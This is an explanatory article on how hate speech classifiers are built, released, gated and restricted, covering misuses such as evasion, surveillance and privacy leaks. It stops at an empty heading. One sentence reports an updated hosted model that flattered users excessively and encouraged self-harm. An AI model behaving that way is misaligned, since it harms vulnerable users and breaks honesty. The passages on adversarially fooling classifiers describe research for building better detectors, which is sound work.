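# Access controls and use restrictions for hate speech classifiers

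## What a hate speech classifier is and how it can be released

A hate speech classifier is a model that takes a piece of content, usually a short text and sometimes an image, and returns a score or label for whether it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Social media companies use these models to find posts that may break their rules, researchers use them to measure online abuse, and companies that build large language models use them to clean training data. The organisation that develops a classifier can set access controls, which determine who may obtain it and in what form, and use restrictions, which forbid particular purposes, such as surveillance, for all users.

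How much control a developer can keep depends on what it hands over, so it helps to know what a classifier physically consists of.

### From a post to a decision

Most hate speech classifiers are small language models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a single task. IMSyPP, an EU-funded project on online hate, made its classifier *hate_speech_en* by training BERT, a general-purpose English language model, on comments from YouTube videos about the Covid-19 pandemic. CLARIN.SI, a Slovenian repository of language data, lists 51,655 comments in the training set. Ten annotators labelled them by hand, and almost every comment was read by two people. According to IMSyPP, the finished model sorts a text into one of four classes: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Its download page holds a 433-megabyte file of model weights, a vocabulary list and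 a few small settings files. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer.

Take an invented post: "Those idiots at the bus company cancelled the 8:15 again." It is rude, but it attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into words and word fragments and swaps each one for a number from the vocabulary list. The model combines those numbers with its weights and, in a simple two-class classifier, ends with one raw value for "hateful" and another for "not hateful". Suppose the values are −0.2 and 0.6. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

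score = e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(0.6)) ≈ 0.31

The operator then needs a threshold, the score above which it treats content as hateful. At a threshold of 0.5, the bus post passes. An operator more worried about missing hate speech might choose 0.3, which would make the same post a false positive, meaning harmless content that the classifier labels hateful. The operator also decides what to do with a post labeled hateful. It could delete the post, show it to fewer people, or queue it for a human moderator. The weights file contains neither the threshold nor the consequence, so a person who downloads a classifier chooses both.

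*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's hosted toxicity scorer, warns against reading a score of 0.31 as a 31% chance that the post is hateful. It argues that such scores correspond neither to how severe the content is nor to how far human annotators agree about it, and that researchers tend to pick thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

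No score threshold seems to separate hateful posts well from other content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested the best publicly available classifier for each of eight languages on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, which native speakers had annotated. Only about 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. No threshold caught most of them without also catching large amounts of other content, and of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. The classifiers were much better at ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. These results make a decent case for using scores to order a queue for human reviewers, but a poor one for automatic deletion. A developer who wants its classifier used only to order review queues has to write that into the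 terms, because the same weights work equally well for automatic deletion.

### Toxicity, hate speech and written policies

A toxicity model could reasonably give the bus post a high score, but a hate speech classifier should not. Although people often use the two terms interchangeably, toxicity is the broader category and covers rude or disrespectful language whether or not it targets a group. Hate speech must target a group. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers using the United Nations definition, which covers attacks or discriminatory language directed at people "on the basis of who they are".

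In practice, developers use the label more loosely than this. Shen and colleagues read the definitions behind the seven most downloaded English hate speech models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other developers' models, and found that only four matched the United Nations definition. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*, a guide to Danish classifiers, defines hateful content by its intent to harm or "cause social chaos" and does not mention protected characteristics. Terms that allow a model "for hate speech detection only" therefore rely on a phrase that developers define differently.

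A small fine-tuned classifier learns its definition of hate speech only from its training labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers what to flag from thousands of examples and is not given the policy that the annotators followed, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. A guard model is a language model trained to judge content against a written policy, which usually includes hate speech as one of several categories. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content together and return a conclusion with their reasoning.

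Some guard models return a plain score instead. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) that receives a yes/no question along with the text or image. It computes its score by applying the formula from the bus example to its raw values for "yes" and "no", with a default threshold of 0.5. Google's ShieldGemma works in much the same way, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). Meta's Llama Guard 4 is less flexible. It judges by its own list of harms unless the user substitutes another, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did to test it on the rules of the social network Bluesky.

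Small classifiers are still useful now that guard models exist. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 120 billion parameters, compared with 125 million for Facebook's most popular hate speech model, and is slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

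The two kinds of model differ considerably in how easily they can be repurposed, which matters for access control. Someone who wants IMSyPP's model to detect another kind of speech has to collect examples and retrain it, whereas with a guard model that accepts any policy, they only have to rewrite a paragraph. OpenAI suggests policies for detecting fake product reviews and discussion of cheating in video games, for example. The design of such a model does little to confine it to hate speech, so any limit on its purpose has to come from the terms it is released under or from access controls.

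### Five forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release for generative AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. Five forms are enough for hate speech classifiers, and the table lists them roughly from most to least open. The order of the second and third rows is not fixed, because a gated classifier with lenient terms can leave a user freer than an ungated one with a restrictive licence.

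| Form of release | What the user holds | What the developer can still change | What it can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | The weights, with broad permission to use and alter them | Later versions only | The download count | Its own download page |
| Download under a licence with use restrictions | The weights, with some purposes forbidden | Later versions and their terms | The download count | Permission, where the licence provides for it |
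| Gated release | The weights, after giving identifying details and accepting terms | Later versions and the conditions of entry | Who asked for the model, but not what they do with it | Future downloads |
| Hosted service (API) | Scores and a means of requesting them, but no weights | The model and the terms, for every user at once | The content each account sends | Access, for one user or for all |
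| No release | Nothing | Everything | Its own use | Nothing is in outside hands |

The biggest difference in this table is between the gated release and the hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once users have the weights, no one can roll back all existing copies. A model host can delete the copy on its own servers, which deters casual users, but determined users can look for a copy elsewhere. Corrections are also hard to enforce. If a developer finds that its classifier flags harmless posts in some dialect, it can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch.

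*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two general-purpose OpenAI models, one hosted by the company and one released for download. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Withdrawing a model also has no effect on its derivatives, which people make by further training or altering it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two such steps from the original.

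A hosted service avoids all this because the developer keeps the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the reasoning to the researcher Toby Shevlane, whose term "structured access" describes offering a capability through an interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. However, users must send their content to someone else's servers and cannot prevent the model from being changed. OpenAI, for instance, offers its moderation classifier under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind that name may change.

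One company can use several forms at once. OpenAI runs that hosted service, uses an unreleased internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a free download built on the same approach as Safety Reasoner. Developers choose a form for each release, so a single release is weak evidence of whether a developer is "open" in general.

### Who may have it and what they may do with it

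A developer can control who gets a classifier without controlling what they do with it, and vice versa. IMSyPP's model has neither restriction, since anyone can download it and its MIT licence permits nearly any use. A&ttack, a Danish classifier in the DaNLP guide, has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use but doesn't limit who may have a copy. A developer could instead require people to give their name and employer before downloading a model, but release the weights under the MIT licence. The developer would then know who had the model but have no contractual ground to object to anything they did with it.

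Gates often carry terms of their own, so a licence alone is a poor guide to how a model may be used. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of general-purpose models released under Apache 2.0, a licence about as permissive as MIT, behind a gated download that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Such a policy is a developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, and a licence or terms of service can make it binding. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) found that the access form for Prov-GigaPath, a medical model, limits it to research, although its Apache licence does not. Merlin, another medical model, has an MIT licence and no gate, so it is freer to use than Prov-GigaPath even though their licences are similarly permissive.

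A researcher agreement combines access controls and use restrictions most fully. It is a contract that allows access only for research and sets obligations on use, sharing and security. For datasets, it is usually called a data use agreement.

### Who makes classifiers, who uses them, and how few of them matter

Meta, Google and OpenAI offer hate speech classifiers, as do university teams such as Cardiff NLP, publicly funded projects such as IMSyPP, and research institutes such as Denmark's Alexandra Institute. Civil society groups also contribute. The non-profit ROOST, for example, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and hosts a community around it. The DaNLP guide describes supporting human moderators as the main use of these classifiers. Language model companies also use them to screen their own products, as OpenAI did when it ran its moderation service over GPT-4's output before launch.

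A few models account for most downloads of hate speech classifiers. Shen and colleagues found 62 English-language hate speech detectors on Hugging Face, with a total of 98,861 downloads in one month. Seven models accounted for 97.3% of those downloads, and one of the seven, from Facebook, had 65,880, or two thirds of the total. The other 55 averaged fewer than 50 downloads each.

No later count of the whole group appears to have replaced this one. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiments with largely the same detectors but did not repeat the search. There are more recent figures for single models. *HateModerate* (2023) reported 54,000 downloads of the Facebook model as of October 2023. By about April 2026, the page for Facebook's *LFTW R4 Target* showed 1,214,729 downloads in a month. These figures don't measure the number of users,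 because one automated system that downloads the model each time it starts can add thousands. By contrast, Cardiff NLP's *Hate Speech Detection* collection lists five models with between 18 and about 1,400 downloads each.

The count excludes hosted services and classifiers that platforms run in-house, and it probably misses most guard models because it relied on a search for the word "hate". Terms attached to the seven leading models would apply to nearly every download counted, whereas a strict gate on one of the other 55 would affect, on average, fewer than 50 downloads a month.

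## The misuses that restrictions are meant to prevent

A restriction only helps if the classifier would give someone a harmful ability that they could not easily get elsewhere. Developers and their critics have raised five main worries. People might learn to evade detection, use a classifier to help generate hateful text, or use it for surveillance and censorship. A released model might expose the people whose posts it was trained on. And users might apply a model to languages or decisions for which nobody has tested it. The evidence for the last worry is much better than the evidence for the other four.

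### Learning what a detector misses

A person who wants to post hateful content on a moderated platform could run drafts through a classifier until one scores below the threshold. A copy of the weights lets them do this in private, as often as they like. If they use a hosted service instead, the developer receives every draft and can close the account. Testing drafts on the platform itself risks a deletion or a ban with each failed attempt.

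Researchers know that this kind of trial and error works because they use it to build better classifiers. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators to write sentences that a classifier would mislabel, and showed them the model's answers as they worked. In the first round, 54.7% of entries fooled the model. The team retrained it on the new examples after each round, and by the fourth round 27.7% of entries fooled it. These figures include harmless sentences that the model labelled hateful, so they don't measure only evasion.

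In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started with a classifier trained on all of that data and asked annotators to include emoji in their entries. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of entries in the first round. One round of retraining, on about 2,000 examples, cut that rate by 24 percentage points. Evidently, a new form of expression can make a classifier easy to evade again after a developer has largely fixed the problem, though the developer can then reduce evasion with fairly little retraining.

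It is less clear how much an evader would gain on a real platform, because platforms often run their own models, and a sentence that fools a public classifier may not fool a private one. Withholding a model's weights also doesn't hide its weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues needed only the scores from Perspective, Google's hosted toxicity scorer, to find that it was wrong on 31% of their 3,930 emoji test cases. In HateBench, Shen and colleagues automated the search for such weaknesses.

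Vidgen and colleagues write that people often try to evade hate speech models, but they give no example. Twitter users may have had little reason to try in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues checked their annotated tweets five months after posting and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online. After controlling for other features of the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely. Evasion is a more serious risk on platforms that enforce their rules strictly.

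### Helping to generate hateful text

Someone could generate many candidate sentences with a language model and use a hate speech classifier's scores to choose among them.

The historical case is ToxiGen, a dataset that Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2022. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote its roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless. For part of the dataset, a hate speech classifier scored possible wordings as GPT-3 wrote, and the system favoured those the classifier would get wrong. This produced hateful statements that scored as harmless, and the reverse. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) lists ToxiGen among the adversarial datasets, which researchers build to expose and correct classifiers' mistakes.

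ToxiGen shows that the technique works, but it isn't a case of misuse, since its purpose was to train better detectors. The classifier's contribution was also limited, because GPT-3 wrote the text and the classifier only made some of it harder to detect.

A language model can produce hateful text without help from a classifier. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted their dataset, *HateModerate*, to include test examples for each of Facebook's 41 hate speech rules. For one rule, their annotators found only three matching examples in existing datasets, so the team had GPT-3 write more. GPT models wrote 1,385 of the 7,704 examples in the finished dataset, with no hate speech classifier guiding them. Human annotators checked the results.

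Anyone can now download language models far more capable than GPT-3, and such a model can also classify its own output, as guard models do, so withholding a small classifier would do little to stop someone from generating hateful text. Withholding it might make it slightly harder to generate text that evades that particular classifier, but this is the evasion problem again.

### Surveillance and censorship

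A state would need a large staff to read the posts of a million people and find who had posted something hateful. A classifier can do the first pass with far fewer staff. The US government has searched social media for hateful speech on a large scale since 2025 as part of immigration enforcement, but the evidence that it uses AI to do so is much weaker than the evidence of the searches.

An executive order of January 20, 2025 directed the Secretary of State to "vet and screen" non-citizens and ensure that they do not "espouse hateful ideology" (Global Freedom of Expression, 2025). On April 9, 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for permanent residence, announced that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS to Begin Screening Noncitizens' Social Media Activity for Antisemitism*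 records that this includes "endorsing" or "promoting" antisemitic activity. The policy took effect immediately and also covers foreigners affiliated with educational institutions (GBH, 2025).

The State Department separately checks visa applicants, many of whom must make their social media profiles public. In August 2026, Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, reported on a leaked memo that extended the requirement to foreign journalists, which the department declined to confirm. The extension was in place by October, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026). International students and skilled workers with H-1B visas were already subject to checks. Public profiles would make automated screening easier because software can collect the posts without the applicant's help.

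The clearest evidence of how officials picked people out comes from a court case. They used human analysts and a private website's list of names for sorting that a classifier might otherwise have done. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled against the administration in a lawsuit by university professors over its attempts to deport pro-Palestinian protesters. Good Morning America's *Judge finds Trump administration violated constitutional rights* reports that officials looked into more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, an anonymous private database that accuses the people it lists of promoting hatred of the US, Israel and Jews. Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025) reports that the judge found the government treated the site as a primary source. About ten analysts, some of whom normally worked on counterterrorism, compiled more than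 100 reports on protesters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*.

The claims about AI mostly concern a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* lists a State Department cable with that title among the trial exhibits, and another on social media vetting. Global Freedom of Expression describes the programme's use of AI as alleged. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in May in a different lawsuit, alleges that the government uses automated tools and AI to monitor non-citizens for their opinions. No court has yet made a finding that supports this allegation. Even if it is true, it would not establish that officials use a hate speech classifier, because "AI" could mean a keyword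 search or a general language model.

Misuse by employers is a more speculative concern. A company could run a downloaded classifier over job applicants' public posts without telling them, and the applicants would have little chance to correct a mistake.

Platforms, by contrast, use classifiers openly, and the dispute is about how much legitimate speech the classifiers remove. Tonneau and colleagues write that platforms have been replacing human reviewers with AI to save money. They argue that this harms free expression and leaves more hate online, because automated moderation without human review makes more mistakes of both kinds.

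### Why most flags can be wrong

Simple arithmetic shows why human review of the flags matters so much. Suppose someone screens 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful, roughly the share that Zheng and colleagues cite for online speech. The classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with the 0.29% share that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter.

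| | 1% of posts hateful | 0.29% of posts hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| Hateful posts flagged (80%) | 8,000 | 2,320 |
| Harmless posts | 990,000 | 997,100 |
| Harmless posts flagged (2%) | 19,800 | 19,942 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 10% |

With h for the share of posts that are hateful, c for the share of those that the classifier catches, and f for the share of harmless posts that it flags, the general formula is:

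share of flags that are right = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

When 1% of posts are hateful, there are 99 harmless posts for every hateful one, so even a 2% error rate on harmless posts produces more wrong flags than right ones. To make 90% of flags right, the developer would have to cut that error rate, f, to about 0.09% while still catching 80% of the hateful posts.

The original classifier could still be quite useful for human review. Reviewers would read 27,800 posts instead of a million, and more than one in four would be hateful. A harmless post in the queue would take a reviewer a few seconds to check, with no effect on its author. The 2,000 hateful posts that the classifier missed would stay up, but reviewers might find fewer hateful posts without it.

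The same numbers are alarming when flags lead to punishment. An operator that acted on every flag would penalise people for 19,800 harmless posts. The problem is worse in visa checks, which judge a person on what may be hundreds of posts. If each harmless post has a 2% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, someone with 100 harmless posts has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain writers and topics, which would spare some people and flag others repeatedly.

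Goldzycher and colleagues ran a German hate speech classifier over one million newspaper sentences, almost none of them hateful, and it flagged 8,056, or about 0.8%. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the highest-confidence flags, and an expert reviewed the ones they labelled hateful. Only 48 were hateful, so about 98.5% of the checked flags were wrong. The team had recently trained the model on mostly hateful examples, which probably made it flag too much. Even so, anyone using it to look for hateful journalists would have wrongly accused many journalists and found almost no hateful ones.

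### Exposing the people whose posts trained the model

Classifiers learn from posts by real people, often collected without their knowledge. A classifier that had learned these people's writing styles could conceivably help a harasser or a government identify who wrote an anonymous post.

In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (August 2026), Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues examined this. They took two older datasets of posts with both hate speech labels and author names, one from Reddit and one from Twitter, and trained three BERT classifiers to detect hate. For the privacy tests, they kept only the 25 or 50 most prolific Reddit users and the 10 most prolific Twitter users.

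The main test checks whether a post's author can be identified from the classifier's internal numbers. BERT converts each post into a list of 768 numbers before classifying it. The researchers collected these lists for posts by known authors, trained a simple statistical model to predict the author from the numbers alone, and tested it on posts they had held back. They repeated the test on plain BERT, which had not been trained to detect hate speech. The table gives the share of posts whose author was correctly identified using each version.

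| Authors to choose from | Always guessing the most frequent author | Plain BERT | Hate speech classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Reddit users | 8.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| 50 Reddit users | 4.5% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| 10 Twitter users | 53.1% | 84.0% | 88.2% |

The classifiers' numbers contain a lot of information about authorship, but so do plain BERT's. Training for hate speech detection reduced the success rate slightly on Reddit and raised it by about four points on Twitter. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the posts' style and subject matter, which any decent language model will pick up.

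Two other measures in the study are harder to interpret. Authorship accounted for about 22% of the variation in hate scores on Reddit and 61% on Twitter. Even a perfect classifier would show some link between author and score, since some people post far more hate than others. The rate of false positives also differed a good deal from author to author, which would be unfair if the difference were real. But the researchers tested each classifier on a fifth of the selected posts, an average of fewer than ten per author for the 25 Reddit users, so much of the difference could be chance.

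The study also models an attacker who does not need the classifier. This attacker trains a new BERT model on public posts by known users to predict who wrote a post. On the Twitter data the model scored 87.2%, against 69.6% for always guessing the most frequent author. On Reddit it beat guessing by only about three points. The guessing baselines differ from those in the table, so these scores are not directly comparable with the table's. Withholding the hate speech classifier would not stop this attack, but restricting access to the posts and author names might.

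To test whether a released model leaks its training data, researchers would give an attacker the weights and ask them to recover a training post, or to tell whether a given post was in the training set. Meisenbacher and colleagues tried neither. Their main test used new posts and required a supply of other posts with known authors. The result is evidence that text identifies its writers and that classifiers preserve some of that information. It does not show whether an attacker could recover or identify training posts from a downloaded classifier.

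The researchers' release decisions fit this reading. They put all three classifiers on Hugging Face, but planned to publish the Twitter data without tweets or user names because of the platform's terms. They also propose AgnoSpeech, a method for protecting the people who wrote the posts before a classifier is trained on them. It removes names and other identifiers, then deletes the words that matter least for detecting hate. On data from 25 Reddit users, one version cut the success rate of author prediction from 39.8% to 16.7% with no loss in hate detection. The method was less effective on Twitter, where a later version cut author prediction from 88.2% to 75.1% and lowered hate detection by about five points. A developer worried about its training data could use a method like this and still release the weights freely.

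### Languages, dialects and decisions that nobody tested

The people most likely to cause this harm usually mean well. A platform, a school or a researcher downloads a popular classifier, applies it to text unlike anything in its training data, and trusts the scores. Access to the model makes this mistake possible, and there is plenty of evidence that it happens.

Tonneau and colleagues found that even the best public classifiers performed particularly poorly on non-European languages. They then simulated a system in which classifiers rank tweets and human moderators read the highest-scoring ones. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate in German. Arabic required at least ten times as many for a comparable result, partly because detection was weaker and partly because of the volume of tweets. A company that tested its system in German and then used it in Arabic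 would badly overestimate how well it worked.

Classifiers also tend to mistake mentions of a group for attacks on it. Goldzycher and colleagues trained a German classifier on existing datasets and tested it on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that test one skill at a time. It recognised 99% of explicit expressions of hatred, but correctly classified only 36% of neutral statements that mentioned a protected group and 24% of positive ones, labelling the rest as hateful. It also misjudged most sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Used to remove posts, it would have silenced many of the people it was supposed to protect. After the team added its own adversarial examples to the training data, accuracy rose to 94% on the neutral statements and 77% on the positive ones.

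Commercial systems had similar trouble. Vidgen and colleagues report that Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful sentences in the English version of HateCheck but only 48% of the harmless ones. Kirk and colleagues found that its error rates differed between target groups, with particularly unbalanced results for women and disabled people. In one of their tests, it correctly labeled as harmless only about a third of plain statements that a new manager belonged to a protected group. These tests date from 2020 and 2021 and use short artificial sentences designed to be difficult. Still, when Zheng and colleagues tested four widely used detectors in 2023, all but OpenAI's had high failure rates on harmless examples chosen to resemble hateful ones.

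Vidgen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that many models treat slurs as hateful however people use them, even when the targeted group has reclaimed the word. The best-known study of dialect, by Maarten Sap and colleagues in 2019, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from their training data, where annotators unfamiliar with the dialect had mistaken ordinary expressions for abuse.

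A classifier can also fail on text by new writers, even in a language it was trained on. Vidgen and colleagues found that a model did well on text by the same annotators who had written its training examples, but performance dropped substantially on text by annotators whose work they had kept out of the training data. A developer's published accuracy may therefore be too high for anyone whose users did not help write the training set.

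Whether a classifier is being misused depends on the decision it is used for as well as the text it is applied to. A model that nobody has checked against a platform's rules may miss content those rules forbid. For example, Facebook bans offers to change people's sexual orientation, but public datasets barely cover them. Newer language models have not made automatic enforcement reliable either. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, it caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great deal of harmless content.

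An identity check before download would do little to prevent these misuses, since the users are often people a developer would approve. Clear information about which languages and uses the developer has tested would help more, perhaps along with a licence that forbids automated decisions about individuals.

### What developers concluded about their own work

The teams behind *Learning from the Worst*, *HATEMOJI* and the German dataset all published statements about misuse, and all three released their work openly.

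Vidgen and colleagues considered two misuses, evading detectors and training a hate speech generator, and concluded that the benefits of release "arguably" outweigh a small risk. They reasoned that they had reported no new weaknesses in detectors, that their models still had limitations, and that their dataset was too small and unsuitable to train a powerful generator. The first reason is fair, but access to the model could still help an evader, as their annotators' success at fooling it suggests. The second is odd because evaders look for a model's limitations. The third was plausible in 2020 but has become less important because people who want a generator no longer need to train one.

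Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that hateful users could take inspiration from examples that had defeated commercial systems, but cited the earlier team's conclusion that the risk was small. That team had relied partly on having revealed no new weaknesses, whereas the emoji study was designed to reveal some. The emoji study's own results support a stronger argument, which is that publishing the examples lets other developers improve their models in the same way. Perspective scored 69% on the study's test and the starting model 78%, while the retrained models reached about 87%.

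Goldzycher and colleagues thought it improbable that people trying to evade detection would learn anything critical from their dataset that researchers had not already discussed in public, and pointed out that it would help platforms defend themselves. They offer only their own judgement for the first claim, but they have good evidence for the second, because training on the dataset raised their classifier's scores by 18 to 20 percentage points on two tests.

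They were also the only team of the three to discuss surveillance and censorship. In their statement, they accept that people could adapt most research on content moderation for these purposes, but argue that abandoning the research would leave marginalised groups unprotected. They cite no case of such misuse and do not estimate how likely it is. They also compare doing the research only with abandoning it, and do not discuss restricting the dataset to approved users or releasing it under terms that forbid surveillance.

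## How gated access and researcher agreements work

To limit a classifier to approved users, a developer needs a way to collect requests and a set of terms for people to accept. Hugging Face has built-in tools for both, and the terms can range from a single sentence to a full contract. Researcher agreements are among the longer ones and set rules for copying, publishing and eventually deleting the material. Whatever the terms, the developer relies heavily on applicants being honest.

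### A request on Hugging Face

Suppose a university team wants to gate its new hate speech classifier. As Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains, models have no gate by default, and a developer turns one on from the model's settings page. From then on, anyone who wants the files must share their username and email address with the developer. To ask for more, the team adds a few lines to the top of its model card, the page that describes the model. An invented example:

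```
extra_gated_prompt: "You agree not to use this model to monitor individuals."
extra_gated_fields:
  Institution: text
  Country: country
  Planned use: text
  I will not pass on the model weights: checkbox
```

The first line is a message that users see with the form. The other lines create two text boxes, a country menu and a checkbox. Many developers may not need any of these additions. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study whose annotators recorded how Hugging Face models were gated, separated gates that ask only for a username and email address from those that ask for more information or agreement to specific terms.

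People can see that a gated model exists before they have access to it. The page for *wildguard*, a guard model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, shows visitors the notice "You can list files but not access them". To access the files, they have to log in, fill in a form in a web browser and click to agree.

Developers who gate files on Hugging Face choose between automatic and manual approval. Under automatic approval, the default, users get access as soon as they submit the request form. Under manual approval, users wait until the developer accepts or rejects their request. Hugging Face emails the developer about new requests, either once a day or as they arrive. Developers can also write a program that approves requests by rules they set. When Meta first released Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, it screened people through an application on its own website instead.

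Approval covers one person's account, so each member of an organisation who wants the classifier has to request access separately. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same rule for data. A user who downloads the files with a program rather than a browser has to supply a token, a string of characters that identifies their account. Members of the developer's own organisation don't have to request access unless the developer requires it.

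On Hugging Face, the developer can withdraw access at any time in three ways, whether approval is automatic or manual. Rejecting a user blocks them from asking again. Cancelling an approval puts the existing request back in the queue. Resetting an approval removes access and emails the user, asking them to accept the terms and apply again.

A developer who only wants more information, since the form may be incomplete, would do better to reset an access request than reject it, because the user can then try again. In a 2026 public post, *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked Meta to reopen a rejected request for an image model, giving a university affiliation and a non-commercial research purpose.

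### What the developer learns

The developer can download a report that lists each user's name, username and email address, along with the status and time of their request. Answers to any extra questions appear in the model's settings. Hugging Face's procedure does not verify these answers. Under manual approval, the developer can look the person up, but a real researcher can still give a false purpose. The developer can also choose to block users in the European Union, but the block relies on IP addresses, which a VPN can disguise.

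After downloading the files, a user can run the classifier without contacting Hugging Face, so the developer doesn't see which posts they score, what threshold they choose or what happens to the people who wrote the posts. The developer also doesn't see whether the user gives a colleague a copy or trains a derivative model. Withdrawing access only prevents another download from that account.

The list of names is still useful. If the university team discovers that its classifier flags harmless posts in some dialect, it can email everyone who requested the model, which it could not do if people could download the model without registering. The list also shows who accepted the terms, in case of a later dispute.

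Collecting the list has a drawback for users, however. The forum post *Repos should not be allowed to require contact information* complains that developers collect names and email addresses "with no explanation as to why", and asks that they at least be required to publish a privacy policy. This seems a fair request for hate speech classifiers, since people who study online hate could be harassed if the list leaked.

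### The few classifiers with restricted access

Gated hate speech classifiers appear to be rare, though nobody seems to have counted them. The Facebook model that accounts for most downloads is free to download, as is IMSyPP's.

One exception is based on that same Facebook model, which Linkspreed, a company that develops AI for social networks, fine-tuned to detect hate speech in English and German. According to Linkspreed's *Model Card for LS-W4-Aero-roberta-r4-hate-speech*, users must share their contact information and accept conditions, which they can read only after logging in. The card also lists uses to avoid, including "Legal judgments or enforcing penalties" and "Automated censorship without human oversight".

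Those exclusions are sensible, given how often a classifier's flags can be wrong. But the card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which contains no such limits, so the exclusions may be only advice unless the conditions behind the login repeat them. The gate also restricts very little, because anyone can download Facebook's original and fine-tune it on German examples. The model card showed 31 downloads in a month, a tiny fraction of the original's total.

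*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which its fine-tuned models and datasets would be available only on request and "subject to a declaration of intent". The research team cited the sensitivity of the hateful text it had generated with language models to train and test classifiers. Anyone who wants the classifier must write down what they plan to do with it. A declaration won't stop someone determined to lie, but it would make it difficult to claim later that a forbidden use was a misunderstanding.

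AI2's WildGuard covers more than hate speech, which is only part of one of its 13 categories of harm. *Model Card for WildGuard* shows a form that asks for the user's full name, organisation, location, email address and intended use. The user also has to tick four boxes, one of which begins "I agree to use this model for research purposes". AI2 automatically grants access to anyone who completes the form, whatever use they describe. The description could still help AI2 show later that someone had misled it.

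### Requests that the authors review

Researchers who want to read each request can also use Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, which lets them publish a description of their files while restricting the files themselves. Shen and colleagues used this option for the code and data of HateBench, so readers must ask for access. The restriction makes sense because part of their work automates the search for hateful text that detectors miss. The procedure is similar to manual approval on Hugging Face, but Zenodo is designed to archive research files, whereas Hugging Face's software can load a gated model directly into a user's program.

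Authors can also run the whole process themselves. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) describes a set of 4,731 test sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to imitate particular kinds of hateful or harmless speech. The sentences exposed weaknesses that an older test had missed in a leading classifier. The authors planned a request form for the dataset and source code, and said they would review each request and "grant access only for plausible intended uses".

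Requiring a plausible purpose is a fairly weak check, because a reviewer can tell whether a project makes sense but not whether the applicant will carry it out. A more basic problem is that a footnote in the same paper gives a public GitHub address for the code and dataset. If the files there are complete, anyone can skip the form.

Reviewing requests by hand may also take someone's time for years. A doctoral student who released a classifier might leave the university, and requests would then go to an inbox that nobody reads. A shared address and a written rule for deciding requests would help, though few small projects can promise to maintain either indefinitely.

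### ISAAC, a detailed case

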